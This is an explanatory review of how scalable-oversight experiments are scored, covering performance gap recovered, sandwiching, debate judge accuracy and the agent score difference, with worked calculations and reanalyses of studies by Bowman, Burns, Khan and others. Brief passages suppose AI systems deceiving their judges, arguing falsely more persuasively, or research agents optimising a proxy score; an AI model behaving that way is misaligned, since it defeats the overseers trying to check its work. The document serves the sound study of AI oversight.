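# Shared measures in scalable oversight experiments: performance gap recovered, sandwiching and debate accuracy

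## How oversight methods are tested when the experimenters know the answers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system reliably even when the system is better at the task than its supervisor. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model, and may supply labels, rewards, critiques or verdicts. Developers steer current systems largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. This works only if they can tell good answers from bad ones.

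The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the concern was that supervisors have too little time. In its running example, a user could judge an office-cleaning robot's work well by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from easier checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. By 2022 the concern had shifted to the supervisor's ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined the problem as overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The evidence about oversight methods comes from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives both definitions, notes that there is no documented case of a leading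 AI company using such methods in production.

Oversight experiments in which the experimenters know the answers repeatedly use the same few measures: the performance gap recovered when a weak model trains a strong one, the "sandwiching" of a model between non-experts and experts, and the accuracy of judges who read debates between AI systems. Researchers may reuse these measures because they agree on what successful oversight is, or just because the measures are easy to run and compare. This matters because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out, AI research agents now optimise directly for the performance gap score. If that score doesn't track successful oversight, the agents will get better at something else.

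### Why nobody can score the real case

Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers want to know they are doing a better job on tasks where they cannot say what a better job would be. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. To score an oversight method on that task, someone would have to know whether the code does what the user wanted and whether it is safe to run. But if someone knew that, the overseer could ask them and would hardly need the method. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that once systems surpass expert knowledge, there are no ground-truth labels to rely on.

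This does not hold for everything an AI system might do better than people. A reader or a computer program can check a proof that neither could have found. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree about it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to supervise (people can see whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one). Supervision is difficult on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of experiments implies about the safety of the next model. An overseer's approval is then poor evidence that the work is right, and averaging over more overseers who make the same mistakes does not help.

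Testing oversight directly can also be dangerous. Joshua Clymer notes in the post *Testbed evals* that an AI system's behaviour can look good without being good, and that developers cannot observe some behaviour without running the risk they want to measure. For example, they should not give a system the means to do serious harm just to find out whether it will. A direct trial would also have taught Bowman and colleagues little, because the models of 2022 were weak enough that elaborate oversight techniques were often unnecessary and cumbersome.

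Clymer compares AI safety to aerospace, where engineers test parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers first because launching a rocket is an expensive way to test them. He calls the equivalent in AI safety a testbed, a problem analogous to the real one and much easier to grade. Any inference from a testbed to the real problem depends entirely on the analogy between them, which can fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate, and extra computing resources for weaker overseers, among the field's common themes, but warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems.

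### The common template

To build a stand-in, experimenters choose a task where somebody knows the answers, then find or create an overseer who does not. They can recruit people without the relevant expertise, impose a time limit, use a smaller model as the overseer, or let the AI systems read material that the overseer cannot (information asymmetry). In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to the AI systems but not to the judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in a model's training data, which would bring the stand-in closer to the fuzzy tasks that worry them.

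The experiments have the same parts whatever the handicap. An overseer, the less able party, supplies labels, rewards or verdicts on the work of a more able system. The experimenters know the correct answers, called the ground truth, and hide them from the overseer. They also need two reference scores. The floor is the starting score, usually the overseer's score without help. The ceiling is the score they treat as the best attainable, taken from experts or from a strong model trained on ground truth. They then run the oversight method and compare its score with the floor and ceiling.

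| Part | Sandwiching | Debate about a hidden text | Weak model trains strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Non-experts | Judge who has not read the text | Small model |
| More able system | Model with relevant knowledge | Debaters with access to the text | Large model |
| Source of ground truth | Experts or an answer key | Answer key | Correct labels in the dataset |
| Usual floor | Non-experts alone | Judge with neither text nor debate | Small model's own score |
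| Usual ceiling | Experts | Judge who has the text | Large model trained on correct labels |

The experiments differ more in vocabulary than in design. Khan and colleagues use a "naive" judge and an "expert" judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, run essentially the same two conditions and call them question answering without and with the article. Burns and colleagues use the terms weak performance and strong ceiling performance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already described a similar pair for an agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. The proposed baseline is an agent that ignores the attempts without a visible reward, and the hope is to learn almost as well as if every attempt had one.

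### The three yardsticks and the formula

Sandwiching is a test in which non-experts oversee a model more capable than they are, and the result is checked by experts or against an answer key. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a language model that has absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People with no clinical training try to get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians then judge how well the non-experts did. Sandwiching doesn't prescribe a metric, but accuracy is the obvious one when there is an answer key.

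In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on stories of about 5,000 words, and do not show the judge the story. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the candidate answers, and 88% after a debate.

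Performance gap recovered (PGR) comes from experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. The weak model labels a set of examples, mistakes included, and the strong model trains on those labels. When Burns and colleagues let a model at the level of GPT-2 supervise GPT-4 on language tasks in this way, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the two. The general formula is:

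PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 90%, and the oversight method produces 75%. Then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the method did no better than the floor, 1 means it reached the ceiling, and a negative value means it did worse than the floor.

PGR can also be calculated when no model trains another. Khan and colleagues also used language models as judges, which scored 48% with neither text nor debate, 76% with debate, and 92.5% with the full text. Those accuracies give a PGR of about 0.63. This doesn't show that debate is better than the method that recovered "about half" the gap for GPT-4, because the tasks differ and both ends of the scale are defined differently. The top of the scale is a judge who has the story in one case and a large model trained on correct labels in the other.

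### A template, a formula and a standard for success

Researchers could use the same template without using the same scoring formula. Even if they shared both, they could still disagree about what counts as success, that is, what result would justify relying on a method.

PGR is also used outside oversight research. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name and formula in work on reducing the cost of running language models. Its software sends each query to either a cheap model or an expensive one, and PGR is the share of the quality gap between the two that the combination recovers. Ong and colleagues note that a router that always picks the expensive model gets a perfect 1 and saves nothing, so they have to read PGR together with the number of calls to that model. Nobody oversees anything in this set-up, so a shared formula is very weak evidence of a shared idea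 of oversight.

The template is better evidence, since people who adopt it have at least accepted the analogy between a non-expert today and a human facing a superhuman system later. It still leaves the standard open, and the standards that researchers state do not obviously coincide:

- For Kenton and colleagues, strong evidence for debate would be a judge who does significantly better than one without the article, and even as well as one who has it. That is a standard about the level of the score.
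- The same paper treats it as a key objective that judge accuracy should rise as AI systems become more capable, and Khan and colleagues test for this too. Here the slope matters, and a method with a high score today could fail.
- Bowman and colleagues want a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no expert to check them, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models. A single accuracy figure cannot establish that, because the non-experts also need good grounds for their confidence.
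- Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider judge accuracy the wrong measure. They want to know how much more reward an AI system earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

Some of this spread may come from not specifying what an oversight method is for. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish a training method that makes honesty the best policy for a model from a check that detects false statements while the model is in use. A reasonable standard for the check could be a poor one for the training method.

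### Signs of agreement and signs of convenience

If researchers do share a standard, we would expect them to defend their choice of measure on grounds of validity, by arguing that a score on the stand-in tracks performance in the case they care about. Burns and colleagues do some of this when they list disanalogies in their own set-up. For instance, future systems will probably be very good at imitating human errors, while today's large models may not be especially good at imitating the errors of small ones, so the experiment's results may look too hopeful. Stated reasons are weak evidence of a shared standard, though, because people can supply them after the fact.

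Researchers who agreed on shared measures would use the same floors and ceilings for the same kind of task, because moving either one changes a method's score even when the method stays the same. They would also set a common threshold for performance gap recovered (PGR) or judge accuracy, above which they would consider a method good enough to rely on, or at least good enough to stop looking for a better one.

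If sandwiching, judge accuracy and performance gap recovered all ranked several oversight methods in the same order, they would probably be measuring something in common. This would be stronger evidence than the other signs, because copying an earlier paper can produce identical floors and ceilings but is unlikely to produce matching rankings from different kinds of experiment.

Papers also show signs that a design was chosen for convenience. One sign is a reason based on cost or available labels. Kenton and colleagues used language models in place of human non-experts "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". Michael says that repeatable tests of sandwiching are quite difficult to devise, and that reading comprehension with long texts is a common proxy. Another sign is reuse of an earlier paper's design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the three training runs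 and the PGR formula from Burns and colleagues, and notes that other work has done the same. Kenton and colleagues based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues wherever they could. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also means that ten papers with the same design may reflect only one decision about it.

Settings that vary freely are another sign that a measure is shared for convenience, but this sign is harder to interpret. If each group picks its tasks, models and reference scores based on what is at hand, the groups share little more than the measure's name. Yet Clymer argues that testbeds should vary in every respect that is irrelevant to the core analogy, much as a medical trial benefits from a mixed sample of patients. Variation is evidence of convenience only when nobody has a reason for it, or when it affects parts that should stay fixed, especially the floor and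 the ceiling.

Researchers can choose a method both because it is convenient and because they agree that its results are valid. Engineers use wind tunnels because they are cheaper than launches and because the results carry over to flight. Bowman and colleagues replaced their experts with an existing answer key, which made the experiment much simpler to run. They acknowledged that this gave them a less precise idea of the best attainable performance, but argued that progress in the simpler setting was still progress on the general problem. So a practical reason for a choice does not rule out agreement that it is valid. Convenience alone becomes a more likely explanation when researchers give a practical reason and nobody has offered, or tested, a reason to think the results are valid.

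## What the formulas count and what they leave out

A convenient measure is valid only if its score changes when oversight gets better or worse and stays the same otherwise. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can change even when the method has not, and judge accuracy can be high even when there is no oversight.

### How PGR changes when the method does not

Of the three scores that go into PGR, only the result belongs to the method. The table starts from the earlier example, with its PGR of 0.5, and then varies the scores:

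| Floor | Result | Ceiling | PGR | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 90 | 0.50 | |
| 60 | 54 | 90 | −0.20 | Result below the floor |
| 60 | 93 | 90 | 1.10 | Result above the ceiling |
| 60 | 75 | 80 | 0.75 | Weaker ceiling |
| 45 | 75 | 90 | 0.67 | Weaker floor |
| 80 | 78 | 76 | 0.50 | Ceiling below the floor |

PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling is a measured score, not an upper limit. A judge who has the story can still misread it, and a strong model can learn badly from correct labels. In the last row, the method did worse than the floor but still gets 0.5, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. An even lower result of 70% would get 2.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases.

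The row with the weaker ceiling is more worrying because nothing about its score of 0.75 looks wrong. An experimenter who trains the ceiling model carelessly makes the method look better. Burns and colleagues guarded against a version of this problem when they worked on reward models, which predict which answers people prefer. They gave the strong model extra training on the text of the answers, without the preference labels. This step also helped models trained on correct labels, so they applied it to the ceiling model too. Suppose the floor is 60% and the step raises the result from 66% to 70% and the ceiling from 80% to 84%. PGR then rises from 0.30 to 0.42, but it would have risen to 0.50 if the ceiling had been left at 80%.

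A small gap between floor and ceiling magnifies noise. One extra point in the result raises PGR by 1 / (ceiling − floor), which is 0.03 when the gap is 30 points and 0.25 when it is 4. The floor and ceiling have sampling errors as well. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of PGR is approximately

√(s_result² + (1 − PGR)² · s_floor² + PGR² · s_ceiling²) / (ceiling − floor)

where each s is the standard error of that score. With 1,000 test questions, scores of 60, 75 and 90 give a PGR of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.055. Scores of 73, 75 and 77 also give 0.5, but the standard error is about 0.42, so the data hardly rule out a useless method or a perfect one. Testing all three on the same questions usually helps, because some of the errors cancel.

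PGR also depends on the unit used to measure performance. Switching from accuracy to the error rate leaves it unchanged, but switching to log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate) changes the 0.50 in the table's first row to 0.39.

Researchers who test many tasks also have to combine the scores. Suppose one method has a PGR of 0.6 on four tasks and −3 on a fifth, and a rival has 0.3 on all five. The first method has the higher median, 0.6 to 0.3, but the lower mean, −0.12 to 0.3. Which summary is fairer depends on the size of the fifth task's gap. If the gap is 1 point, the method lost only 3 points there, which may be noise. If the gap is 20 points, accuracy fell by 60 points, and the median doesn't reflect that. Burns and colleagues reported a median over 22 language tasks, so the ten lowest scores could be any amount lower without changing it. Researchers can also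 divide the total points gained across all tasks by the total of the gaps. If the gaps are 20 points on each of the first four tasks and 1 point on the fifth, the first method scores 0.56.

PGR also leaves out whether the strong model would do better if trained directly on the few correct labels that the weak model learned from. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this with an outperforming ratio, which is the error of a strong model trained on those labels divided by the error of the strong model trained by the weak one. Suppose the weak model's error is 0.20, its student's is 0.10, the ceiling's is 0.05, and direct training gives 0.08. PGR is a respectable 0.67, but the ratio is 0.8, and any ratio below 1 means direct training works better. In some of the paper's simulations, the student had a lower error than its supervisor but a higher error than the directly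 trained model. This is less of a problem for the analogy with superhuman systems, where nobody may have the correct labels.

### Equal scores, different errors

Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the ceiling is 90. Two methods each train a strong model, the student, that gets 75 right.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and student both right | 60 | 40 |
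| Student corrects the supervisor | 15 | 35 |
| Student wrong where the supervisor was right | 0 | 20 |
| Supervisor and student both wrong | 25 | 5 |
| Questions on which they agree | 85 | 45 |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Method A's student inherited all its errors from the supervisor, so the supervisor would catch none of them by checking the student's answers against its own. Method B's student made mostly new errors. The supervisor could in principle catch 20 of them, but it disagrees with the student on 55 questions and is wrong on 35 of those. The two students' errors could also differ in importance. If ten of the questions ask whether a program is safe to run, one student might get all ten wrong and the other none, yet both would have the same PGR.

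The cancellation comes from averaging before subtracting. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result for a different problem, telling whether a model that memorised test questions has returned to the level it would have reached without memorising them. If its chance of solving a question is too high by some amount on half the questions and too low by the same amount on the rest, the gap between the averages is zero even though the chance is wrong on every question. They instead subtract question by question and average the absolute differences.

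*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) uses the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Burns and colleagues report the student's agreement with the supervisor separately for questions the supervisor got right and questions it got wrong, which would distinguish method A from method B. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) counts the cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak model is unsure. This metric needs no ceiling model, but Osooli and colleagues have not shown that training against it reduces such failures.

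### What the theory of misfit predicts

It is odd that a student trained to copy flawed labels should beat the source of those labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain it through misfit, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels once training is over. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

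so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it failed to copy.

In the geometric proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and squared error is squared distance. The student can reach only some points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the weak labels. If the truth is also reachable, and so is any blend of two reachable points, then the lines from the student's point to the weak labels and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. If the angle were narrower, a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the weak labels, so it would not have been at the closest point. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges into the inequality.

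For example, suppose the truth is at (0, 0) and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. A supervisor at (1, 2) has a squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, and its student lands on (1, 0), with a misfit of 4 and an error of 1. A supervisor at (2, 1) also has an error of 5, but its student lands on (2, 0), with a misfit of 1 and an error of 4. Most of the second supervisor's error lies along the horizontal axis, where the student can reproduce it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this point to several supervisors. In one of its examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

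The inequality rests on four assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and the loss is squared error.
- The student's reachable functions form a convex set, meaning that blends of them are also reachable. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The truth is among those functions, an assumption known as realizability.
- Training finds the exact best fit to the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs.

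The first theorem requires no assumptions about the weak model. A second theorem relaxes the last two conditions but adds error terms, which shrink as the student's best attainable error falls and the sample grows.

Charikar and colleagues bound the absolute drop in squared error, which is the numerator of PGR in those units and does not involve a ceiling. In the ideal case, where the truth is reachable, a student with unlimited correct labels has zero error. The denominator is then the supervisor's error, so PGR is at least the misfit divided by that error. In the example above, this gives 0.8 for the first supervisor and 0.2 for the second. Outside the ideal case, the bound includes error terms, and researchers have to measure the ceiling.

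The connection between misfit and gain does not hold for accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The gain is the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, while disagreement is the sum of the two. Disagreement is therefore an upper limit on the gain, whereas misfit was a lower limit. Methods A and B both gained 15 correct answers, but A disagreed with its supervisor on 15 questions and B on 55. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that all misfit in their setting points towards the truth, whereas in classification the kind of disagreement may matter.

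Their experiments support the theory on the kind of task it covers. On synthetic data and on predictions of molecular properties such as solubility, the gain closely tracked the misfit. They also tried choosing among students by the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which should be an upper limit on the student's error. This picked the best student on two of three molecular datasets. On the third it picked one with an error of 5.0 when another had 3.8. Some of these limits were negative, which a squared error cannot be, so the error terms were far from negligible. When they swapped the models, so that the better one supervised the worse, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if the student is the better model, which is partly what the overseer of a superhuman system wants to find out.

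Later work loosens the assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Their training method reverses the usual direction of comparison between the student's probabilities and the labels, and combines many output layers to avoid the convexity condition. It guarantees lower cross-entropy, which does not necessarily mean more correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound without assuming convexity or realizability.

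Dong and colleagues do bound PGR itself, in a linear model with Gaussian features where the supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in its own training labels. When both models can represent the task almost perfectly,

PGR ≥ 1 − [k + (d_w − k) · d_s / N] / d_w

Here d_w and d_s are the numbers of feature dimensions the weak and strong models use, k measures their overlap, and N is the number of weakly labelled examples. The student inherits noise in the shared dimensions and averages most of it away in the others. With d_w = 200, d_s = 100 and N = 10,000, an overlap of 10 guarantees a PGR of at least 0.94, but an overlap of 90 guarantees only 0.54. The training method is the same in both cases, so a high PGR may reflect the pair of models. In the simulations, PGR could also fall when the supervisor had more correct labels to learn from, even though more labels reduce the supervisor's noise.

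### The case against judge accuracy

Judge accuracy avoids the denominator problem, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject it for two other reasons. They illustrate the first with a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system freely chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Judge accuracy then equals the system's own accuracy. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything would therefore score higher than a weak judge using most careful protocols, even though no oversight was taking place. If the system started lying, accuracy would collapse without any change to the protocol.

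Their second objection concerns the baseline. The natural comparison for a debate is the same judge with no help, but if the debaters have read a story that the judge has not, the judge might improve just because the debate passes on information from the story. Earlier experiments tried to avoid this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer assigned at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider that baseline weak too, since a debate always includes the case for the right answer and a consultancy includes it only half the time. Knowing that debate beats consultancy is useful, but it doesn't help rank protocols.

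Their alternative treats the judge's belief as a reward and compares what honesty and dishonesty earn. Take a question with one true and one false answer, and run the protocol twice. In the first run the AI system argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability p_true. In the second it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer probability p_false. If the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability, the agent score difference (ASD) is

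ASD = ln p_true − ln p_false

With p_true = 0.8 and p_false = 0.6, ASD is −0.22 − (−0.51), or about 0.29. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. A positive ASD means the protocol rewards honesty more than lying. OpenTrust gets ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, which is correct for a protocol that rewards lies and truths equally.

ASD and judge accuracy can rank protocols in opposite orders. In the example just given, the judge is right when the system is honest and wrong when it lies, so judge accuracy is 50% if the system takes each side half the time. If another protocol gives p_true = 0.55 and p_false = 0.45, the judge narrowly favours the truth in both runs, so judge accuracy is 100%, but ASD is only 0.20. The first protocol gives a system a stronger incentive to be honest during training, but I expect almost anyone would prefer the second for catching false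 statements in use.

ASD and judge accuracy agree on each question when two identical debaters speak simultaneously, one for each answer. The judge sees the same debate whichever debater we call the system under test, so p_false = 1 − p_true, and ASD becomes ln [p_true / (1 − p_true)], the judge's log-odds on the truth. This is positive exactly when the judge favours the right answer. The equality can fail if the debaters take turns, because the speaking order can differ between the runs, or if one debater is more persuasive, because it matters which side that debater takes. It can also fail in consultancy, where the judge hears a different case in each run. Even when the equality holds, the average ASD over many questions reflects the judge's confidence rather than the share of correct verdicts, so a few very confident verdicts can outweigh many narrow ones.

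Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with plausible wrong answers written by a language model. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The five agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. They used the Brier score, a squared-error rule, because a logarithm goes to minus infinity when the judge assigns probability 0. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false), which runs from −2 to 2.

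| Protocol | Average ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but its lead over the judge alone is small for a trial with 100 questions and one judge. The judge's score of 1.24 on its own implies that it already assigned about 81% probability to the right answer, so it could handle the questions fairly well without help. ASD was also higher with more persuasive debaters, which is the hoped-for trend as systems improve, though five agents provide only weak evidence of it.

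The trial's main limitation is that its agents were honest or dishonest on instruction. A prompt assigned each one an answer and told it to argue as well as it could. The results therefore depend on current models imitating deception reasonably well, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge. If a model argues less persuasively for answers it recognizes as false, p_false comes out too low and the protocol looks better than it is. A system that had learned to deceive for its own ends might argue for false answers much more persuasively. The researchers also suggest looking at the worst ASD as well as the average, because a protocol that rewards honesty on nearly every question could still reward the one lie that lets vulnerable code through.

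## Experiments in which people oversee a more capable model

In sandwiching experiments, unlike the ASD trial, the overseers are usually people and the errors they have to catch are the model's own.

### The proposal and its rules

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. She wanted researchers to practise overseeing models that already know more than some people about a subject, using fuzzy tasks such as giving health advice. In these experiments, non-experts try to reproduce experts' judgements with help from the model and whatever tools the researchers can build.

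Under her strictest rule, the experts give the model no feedback during training, and the non-experts may not use data from them. One reader worried that medical advice was too easy a test, since developers could fine-tune a model on a corpus of expert advice. The rule forbids this because no such corpus will exist for tasks beyond every expert.

Another reader objected that businesses have had a version of this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but the reader expected the two to write a worse contract together than an owner who knew both would write alone. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might be hard to solve without new ideas, but thought that trying to solve it could produce those ideas.

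In the full procedure described by Bowman and colleagues, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts examine it only after that, comparing it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. The ceiling in this procedure is therefore a well-supervised model, as in weak-to-strong experiments, and the experts' own score is a substitute for it.

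A later forum post listed four things that a sandwiching project needs:

- An "aligned metric", meaning a score based on the judgement of experts or another source of ground truth.
- A model that can do better at the task than the people supervising it.
- Headroom, meaning that ordinary methods fall well short on the metric, and mainly because they train the model towards the wrong objective rather than because it lacks ability.
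- A natural plan for doing better than those methods.

The post rated an example project in which people supervise answers about a long document but each see only short snippets of it. The project got five out of five for its metric, since people who read the whole document can check the answers, but two out of five for headroom, because a larger model would probably do better even with poor supervision. So a project can be very easy to score and still be a weak test of oversight. The metric criterion also favours tasks with clear answers over the fuzzy ones that Cotra had in mind.

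### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues published the first test of the proposal in November 2022. Their model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five to answer questions from MMLU and five to answer questions from QuALITY. Both sets use four-option questions. MMLU draws on practice exams, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could see the story but had only five minutes per question, while the assistant was given the full text.

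Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with the assistant in any way they liked, then answered a different 100 without the assistant, web search or any other outside help. The percentages below are accuracies.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, weighted majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model shown five solved examples | 61.9 | – |
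| Model, best of 20 written chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat its best result by about 10 points on both MMLU and QuALITY, but their confidence was less reliable. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underestimating their accuracy to overestimating it. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

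The experiment relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. First, participants could talk to the model but could not inspect or retrain it. Their success shows that a person and a model can produce good answers together. Developers could then train on those answers, but the experiment did not test whether that would work. Second, the experiment used answer keys in place of experts, so the only ceilings available were published estimates. The QuALITY estimate comes from a team of people who read the stories without a time limit, and the MMLU estimate is a hypothetical score for a committee of experts.

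Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could notice which strategies worked. Overseers of a superhuman system would get no such feedback and would have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable. Participants seem to have learned little about the questions from the feedback, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Any learning would also have helped their unassisted scores, which were measured afterwards.

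The researchers removed one participant from each group of five. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both well above the model. The researchers could not fully exclude cheating, but thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to study overseers who know less than the model. But the floor, the average score of people working alone, then depends partly on who the researchers count as a non-expert. With the removed participant included, the floor on QuALITY would have been about 57% instead of 48.6%.

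### One experiment, several PGRs

Bowman and colleagues did not calculate PGR. Applying the formula to their published QuALITY accuracies gives the following scores:

| Floor | Result | PGR, with a ceiling of 93.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, 48.6 | People with the model, 76.8 | 0.63 |
| Model asked directly, 59.2 | People with the model, 76.8 | 0.51 |
| Best model result, 66.9 | People with the model, 76.8 | 0.37 |
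| Majority vote of people alone, 50.0 | Majority vote with the model, 86.0 | 0.83 |
| Best model result, 66.9 | Majority vote with the model, 86.0 | 0.72 |

People's unaided score is the right floor for measuring whether the assistant helps the overseer, while the best model result is the right floor for measuring whether the overseer adds anything to the model's answers. With the unaided score as the floor, PGR can be high even if the person contributes nothing, since someone who copied the model's best answers would score (66.9 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or 0.41. The PGR of 0.37, which uses the best model result as the floor, is therefore more informative about oversight than the 0.63 measured from the unaided score.

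The higher scores are also defensible, because the 93.5% ceiling is a team result and is arguably better compared with the majority vote than with individuals. All these figures are imprecise. With 100 questions, the standard error of the 76.8% is about 2 to 4 points, depending on how often the four people missed the same questions. If it is 4 points, a shift of one standard error in either direction changes the 0.37 to about 0.2 or 0.5.

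### Checking the model or deferring to it

Even when a person and a model together outscore the model alone, the person may not be overseeing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, people who got the answer right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. The difference was larger in a replication. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy would outscore both the person alone and the model alone without anyone catching an error, but it would stop working once the model could answer every question the person could.

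A rough calculation shows that this could account for the MMLU result. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. They would score 57%, as they did without help. If they copy a model that is right 57% of the time instead of guessing, they score about 76%, close to what they achieved with help. This assumes that people can tell what they know, and that the model does as well on the remaining questions as it does overall, which is probably generous. The number of messages is also weak evidence, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors whatever strategy people used.

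The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the 76.8% that people achieved, and Recchia and colleagues found no link on that dataset between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants could check the model's answers against the story. They reported asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searching the story for a term it had mentioned. This looks more like oversight, but it requires a source that the overseer can search.

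Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people could not succeed as easily by deferring to the model. They gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, and let them question GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right exactly 75% of the time. People scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the model's score. If we take a perfect score as the ceiling, PGR is 0.36 with people's initial score as the floor and −0.16 with the model's score as the floor.

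Some participants caught the model's errors. In 72 conversations, participants ended with the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they had found contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would fail against a model that kept its false claims consistent.

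In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the other group 74%, while GPT-4 scored 75%. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few to give a precise baseline, but with web search alone they scored about as well as the model. People with web search are a harder baseline to beat than people relying on memory, and Bowman and colleagues had prohibited web search in their unassisted condition.

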